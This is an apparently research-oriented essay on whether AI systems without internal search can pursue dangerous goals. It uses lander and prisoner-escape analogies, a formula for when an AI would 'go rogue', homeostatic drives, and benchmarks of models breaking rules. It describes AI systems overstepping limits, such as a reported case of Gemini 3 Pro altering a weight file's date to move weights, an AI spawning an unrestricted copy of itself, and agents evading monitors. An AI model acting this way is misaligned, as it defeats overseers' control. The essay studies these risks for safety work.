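Barnett answered more fully in January 2020 in *Malign generalization without internal search*. He imagined training an agent to land a spacecraft on a pad between two flags. The pad is always red in training, so the agent learns to head for red ground instead of looking for the flags. If the red ground is to its left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. It does the reverse if the red ground is to its right, and fires both at 35% if the red ground is directly below. The agent only matches situations to actions, so it does no internal search.

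If someone then paints the pad blue and a crater red, the agent will steer competently into the crater. Better information won't correct this behaviour, because the agent has already located the red ground accurately. Barnett conceded that "catastrophic" may be too strong a word for this, since the craft lands safely.

To make the case more serious, Barnett imagined a much larger agent with the same structure, whose responses include subroutines such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. Evan Hubinger replied that this is just optimisation in which the situation determines the objective. He was quite uncertain, but he also thought that an agent needs optimisation to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered with the example of someone told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent an objective that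 this person maximises, but it wouldn't explain anything that the instruction doesn't already explain.

Like Barnett's key-seeking agent, the lander skilfully pursues the wrong thing without searching, but this doesn't show that such an agent could be highly dangerous. The larger agent could be highly dangerous, but it does search. Its subroutines do the planning, like the ruler's generals, and the fault lies in the rule that decides what they should plan. A developer who checked only the subroutines would find that each worked correctly and miss the fault.

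### The three prisoners

Another commenter in the 2019 discussion asked readers to imagine designing a prison for three people. Alice thinks only of escape, and she eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as this helps her get out. Carol reads and exercises and has no plan to leave, but she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but he spends about half an hour in scattered moments watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half-hour before bed working out how to escape.

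Bob's days are 96% the same as Carol's, but from the prison designer's point of view he is much more like Alice. Suppose there are five barriers, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five fail independently, a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Alice and Bob would arrange for all five to fail together. Alice would find a way sooner, but the commenter considered this a difference of degree. The commenter concluded that we should ask whether an agent spends any appreciable part of its time optimising for a bad goal.

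The figure for Carol assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose each still fails 10% of the time, but one percentage point of that comes from power cuts that open all five at once. Carol's chance of finding them all open is then about 1%, a thousand times higher, although she still plans nothing. Even in the original prison, if 100,000 Carols each tried the doors once, one would get out on average. A language model may have far more conversations than that, so unplanned failures can happen even if the chance in each conversation is very small.

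Bob has an advantage over Carol even if the barriers fail independently and he can't make them fail. Suppose each barrier is open on one night in ten. Carol has to find all five open on the same night, which takes 100,000 nights on average, or about 274 years. Bob can pass one barrier, hide, and wait for the next to open. If he passes at most one a night, he needs about 50 nights.

To do this, Bob has to remember what he is waiting for, but he doesn't have to compare escape plans. A drive to get out and a memory that maintains his commitment would be enough. The danger therefore comes partly from persistence, which an agent can have without search. The danger also depends on whether Bob keeps his progress. If guards count the prisoners every morning and return him to his cell, his odds are no better than Carol's unless he can make the barriers fail.

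### Weakness of will

Bob escapes because he returns to his plan every evening, but an AI system might not be so consistent. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander suggests that future AI systems may suffer from weakness of will. Training would first give a system quick, instinctive ways of doing its task, and a planning module would develop later, on top of these. At first the module would be worse than the instincts at most things, so the system would learn to rely mainly on instinct. As the module improved, more training should make the system rely on it more, but the system might still sometimes act on instinct against its plan.

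An AI with a system of drives might fail to carry out a harmful plan because one of its drives stops it. This is a conjecture, but something similar happened in the chess network, whose preference for safe positions sometimes stopped it from playing a winning sacrifice it had already found.

But weakness of will could undermine good intentions as well as bad ones. Someone who has resolved not to drink may drink anyway, and an AI that intends to respect a limit could break it on impulse. Alexander expects that single-minded AIs will probably come eventually. If so, weakness of will would offer some protection at first, but less as training improved the system's planning.

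### Does one insatiable drive spoil the mixture?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a mixture of drives offers little protection. An AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always be able to use more matter and energy. This probability grows quickly with the number of drives. If each of 50 drives independently has a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

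The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He doubts that an AI with strange motives must have many different ones, since it might care only about some odd version of reward. More importantly, he argues that an insatiable drive gives an AI a reason to seize power but doesn't determine whether it will try. He says four other things matter: how much it wants the power (ambition), how averse it is to the actions involved (inhibition), how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt (failure aversion), and how content it is with the best option it is allowed (satisfaction).

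We can put these into a simplified formula:

value of going rogue = p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition

Here p is the chance of success, and the AI goes rogue only if the result is greater than its satisfaction. Suppose ambition is 10, failure aversion 3, inhibition 2 and satisfaction 1. If p is 20%, going rogue is worth 2 − 2.4 − 2 = −2.4, so the AI behaves. If p is 95%, it is worth 9.5 − 0.15 − 2 = 7.35, so the AI tries to seize power. Its motives are the same in both cases. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a chance of success close to the one in the second case. He considers that assumption wrong for AIs of intermediate ability whose options people can still restrict.

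He accepts that if an AI optimised the future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build an AI whose long-term motives are good enough to be optimised that hard. He would rather have one that follows instructions safely because of motives about its own actions. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will refuse now, even if this means they will tell five lies later. An AI with a similar attitude to instructions would let people shut it down, even though it could then no longer follow instructions.

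Such motives don't have to be exactly right. An image classifier can be useful even though it makes mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets.

Some AIs will still have to pursue distant results, such as making money for a company over several years. An instruction not to break the law makes this harder, and the AI may find a harmful method that the instruction doesn't cover. With the numbers above and a 40% chance of success, going rogue is worth 0.2, so the AI behaves. If it finds a method that doesn't trigger its inhibition, the value rises to 2.2 and it goes ahead. Gemini 3 Pro did something like this on a small scale when it changed the date on another model's weights so that the rules would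 let it move them.

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange drives. By his argument, a mixture of drives is tolerable for a limited period and in AIs with limited options. The argument also depends on what the drives are for. A drive against certain actions can protect people, but a drive for distant results makes the AI more ambitious.

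### Drives that can be satisfied

Ambition should be lower if every drive has a point at which it has had enough. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that AI systems should have several goals of this kind, as animals do with food, warmth and company. As in the homeostatic model of hunger, too much would be as bad as too little. Pihlakas suggests penalising the square of each deviation from its target:

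penalty = (actual₁ − target₁)² + (actual₂ − target₂)² + …

Suppose two quantities are each 10 units below target and the agent has 10 units to add. If it adds them all to one quantity, the penalty is 0² + 10² = 100. If it splits them equally, the penalty is 5² + 5² = 50. Squaring the shortfalls therefore pushes the agent to work on whichever quantity is furthest from its target. If it had 30 units, it would use 20 and leave the rest, because adding more would overshoot a target and raise the penalty. Pihlakas expects such an agent to rest once its needs are met, and to be easier to interrupt than one that can always gain by doing more.

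One commenter objected that an agent with limited ambitions might build one without those limits. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is too lazy to build a fortress around them. It could rent a server and start a copy of itself with the laziness removed. The copy would keep working to raise the probability that the bin holds 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Having other needs wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could attend to them while the copy built the fortress.

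Pihlakas replied that making the copy has a downside for the agent. A well-designed agent would count the copy's side effects against its own goals, and its makers should hold it responsible for what the copy does. He also presented bounded goals as necessary for safety but not sufficient. He is right about the downside, but it might be tiny. If the AI values certainty about the paperclips at 1, it values the copy's extra work at about 0.0001, so any larger downside would deter it. The protection depends on the AI noticing that downside.

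A further problem is that an agent with recurring needs could keep gathering resources when all its present needs are satisfied, if it can plan for future ones. A person who has eaten enough may still fill a barn with grain because they expect to be hungry again.

Steven Byrnes is sceptical of building such drives into AI. He told a reader that he wouldn't want a robot to have an intrinsic motive to recharge its battery, because robots may one day be powerful and intelligent enough for this to be dangerous. He would prefer it to want only to do what its supervisor wants, or to act ethically, and to recharge as a means to that end. Suppose the supervisor tells it to stand still until its battery runs out. A robot that recharges only to be useful has no reason to disobey, whereas one with a battery drive has little reason to when the battery is full but more as it empties. Tests of a drive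 that can be satisfied should therefore include periods when it isn't.

Byrnes's alternative removes that conflict but relies heavily on one motive. If training gets the wish to help the supervisor slightly wrong, the robot has no other drive to hold it back. Carlsmith thinks motives to follow instructions can tolerate errors, which makes this less worrying, provided those motives are about actions.

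### Do language models know when to stop?

Pihlakas and colleagues have built tests of whether AI agents can keep quantities within bounds. An earlier set had eight simulated environments, in which agents could fail by collecting too much of something they needed only in moderation or by using up a shared resource. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models four simpler tasks: using a renewable resource without exhausting it, keeping one quantity near a target, keeping several near their targets, and balancing goals that have no upper limit but diminishing returns.

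For example, suppose the value of each of two goods is the square root of its amount. With 100 units of one and none of the other, the total value is 10. With 50 of each, it is about 14.1. A model that has learned this should keep the amounts roughly equal.

The models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did each task in ten runs of 100 steps. They often acted sensibly for many steps and clearly understood their goals, but then began to ignore targets, increase a quantity without limit, or pursue one goal and neglect the rest. Sometimes they fell into repeating patterns that imitated their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures systematically resemble the behaviour of a runaway optimiser and are not just confusion.

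So a model prompted with a moderate goal may not have a moderate drive. But it resembles an optimiser only in its behaviour. Language models tend to continue patterns in their text, so a model that has increased a number five times may increase it again just to continue the pattern. Researchers could test this by stopping a run once it has begun to drift, deleting the record of earlier actions, and letting the model continue from the same quantities. If it returned to the targets, imitation of its earlier actions would be the likely cause. If it kept maximising, a learned tendency to get more of whatever it is counting would be more likely.

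The two models are also small and several generations old. Newer evidence covers a broader range of failures. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on 828 cases set in simulated economies. The pressure to break a safety rule came from a user's request, other actors or the agent's own pursuit of a performance target. All eight models broke rules, in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. These overall rates don't separate the three kinds of pressure, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm came from pursuing a single target.

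### Overseeing a system with no single objective

Oversight would be simpler if a network stored one objective that researchers could read. Hubinger pointed out that inner search could help, because researchers might be able to separate a network into parts and examine each. Barnett credits Rohin Shah with noticing that a tool designed to extract a network's objective may fail on a dangerous network that has no such objective.

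Hubinger didn't think an objective with several cases would be much harder to read. If the lander follows red in one situation and blue in another, researchers only need to understand the rule that switches between them. He was more concerned about agents whose objectives change through their own optimisation, as people's seem to. How hard a system of drives is to read depends on how much the drives affect each other. If 20 drives simply add up, researchers have 20 things to measure. If each drive can be on or off and every combination produces different behaviour, there are 2²⁰ cases, or about a million.

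| Task | With one stored objective | With several drives |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the system pursues | Read the objective | List the drives and what activates each one |
| Predict a choice | Compare the outcomes using the objective | Measure how strong each drive is at that moment |
| Correct a fault | Change the objective | Weaken a drive, then check whether another produces the same behaviour |
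| Decide when to test again | After further training | After further training, and whenever needs or surroundings change |

Researchers can't rely on a single reading of a system with several drives. If Bob did all his escape work in one hour a day, a guard who watched him for one random hour would have about a 4% chance of catching him at it. Watching for twenty random hours would raise the chance to 57%, but the guard still couldn't see what Bob was thinking in his cell. An overseer of an AI would need to look for plans inside the network as well as for drives. A plan to get round a monitor deserves attention whether it came from curiosity, a wish for approval or a habit of finishing tasks. Researchers have read plans from small game-playing networks, but the clearest example in language models is still a model planning how to end a line of verse.

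Until those tools improve, developers can also make it harder for an agent to carry out a long plan, whichever drive it serves. They can clear the agent's memory between tasks to remove any unwanted commitment, though this also erases useful knowledge. Developers can use several monitors that are unlikely to make the same mistakes as each other. Three copies of one model may all miss the same trick, so they could give little more protection than one.
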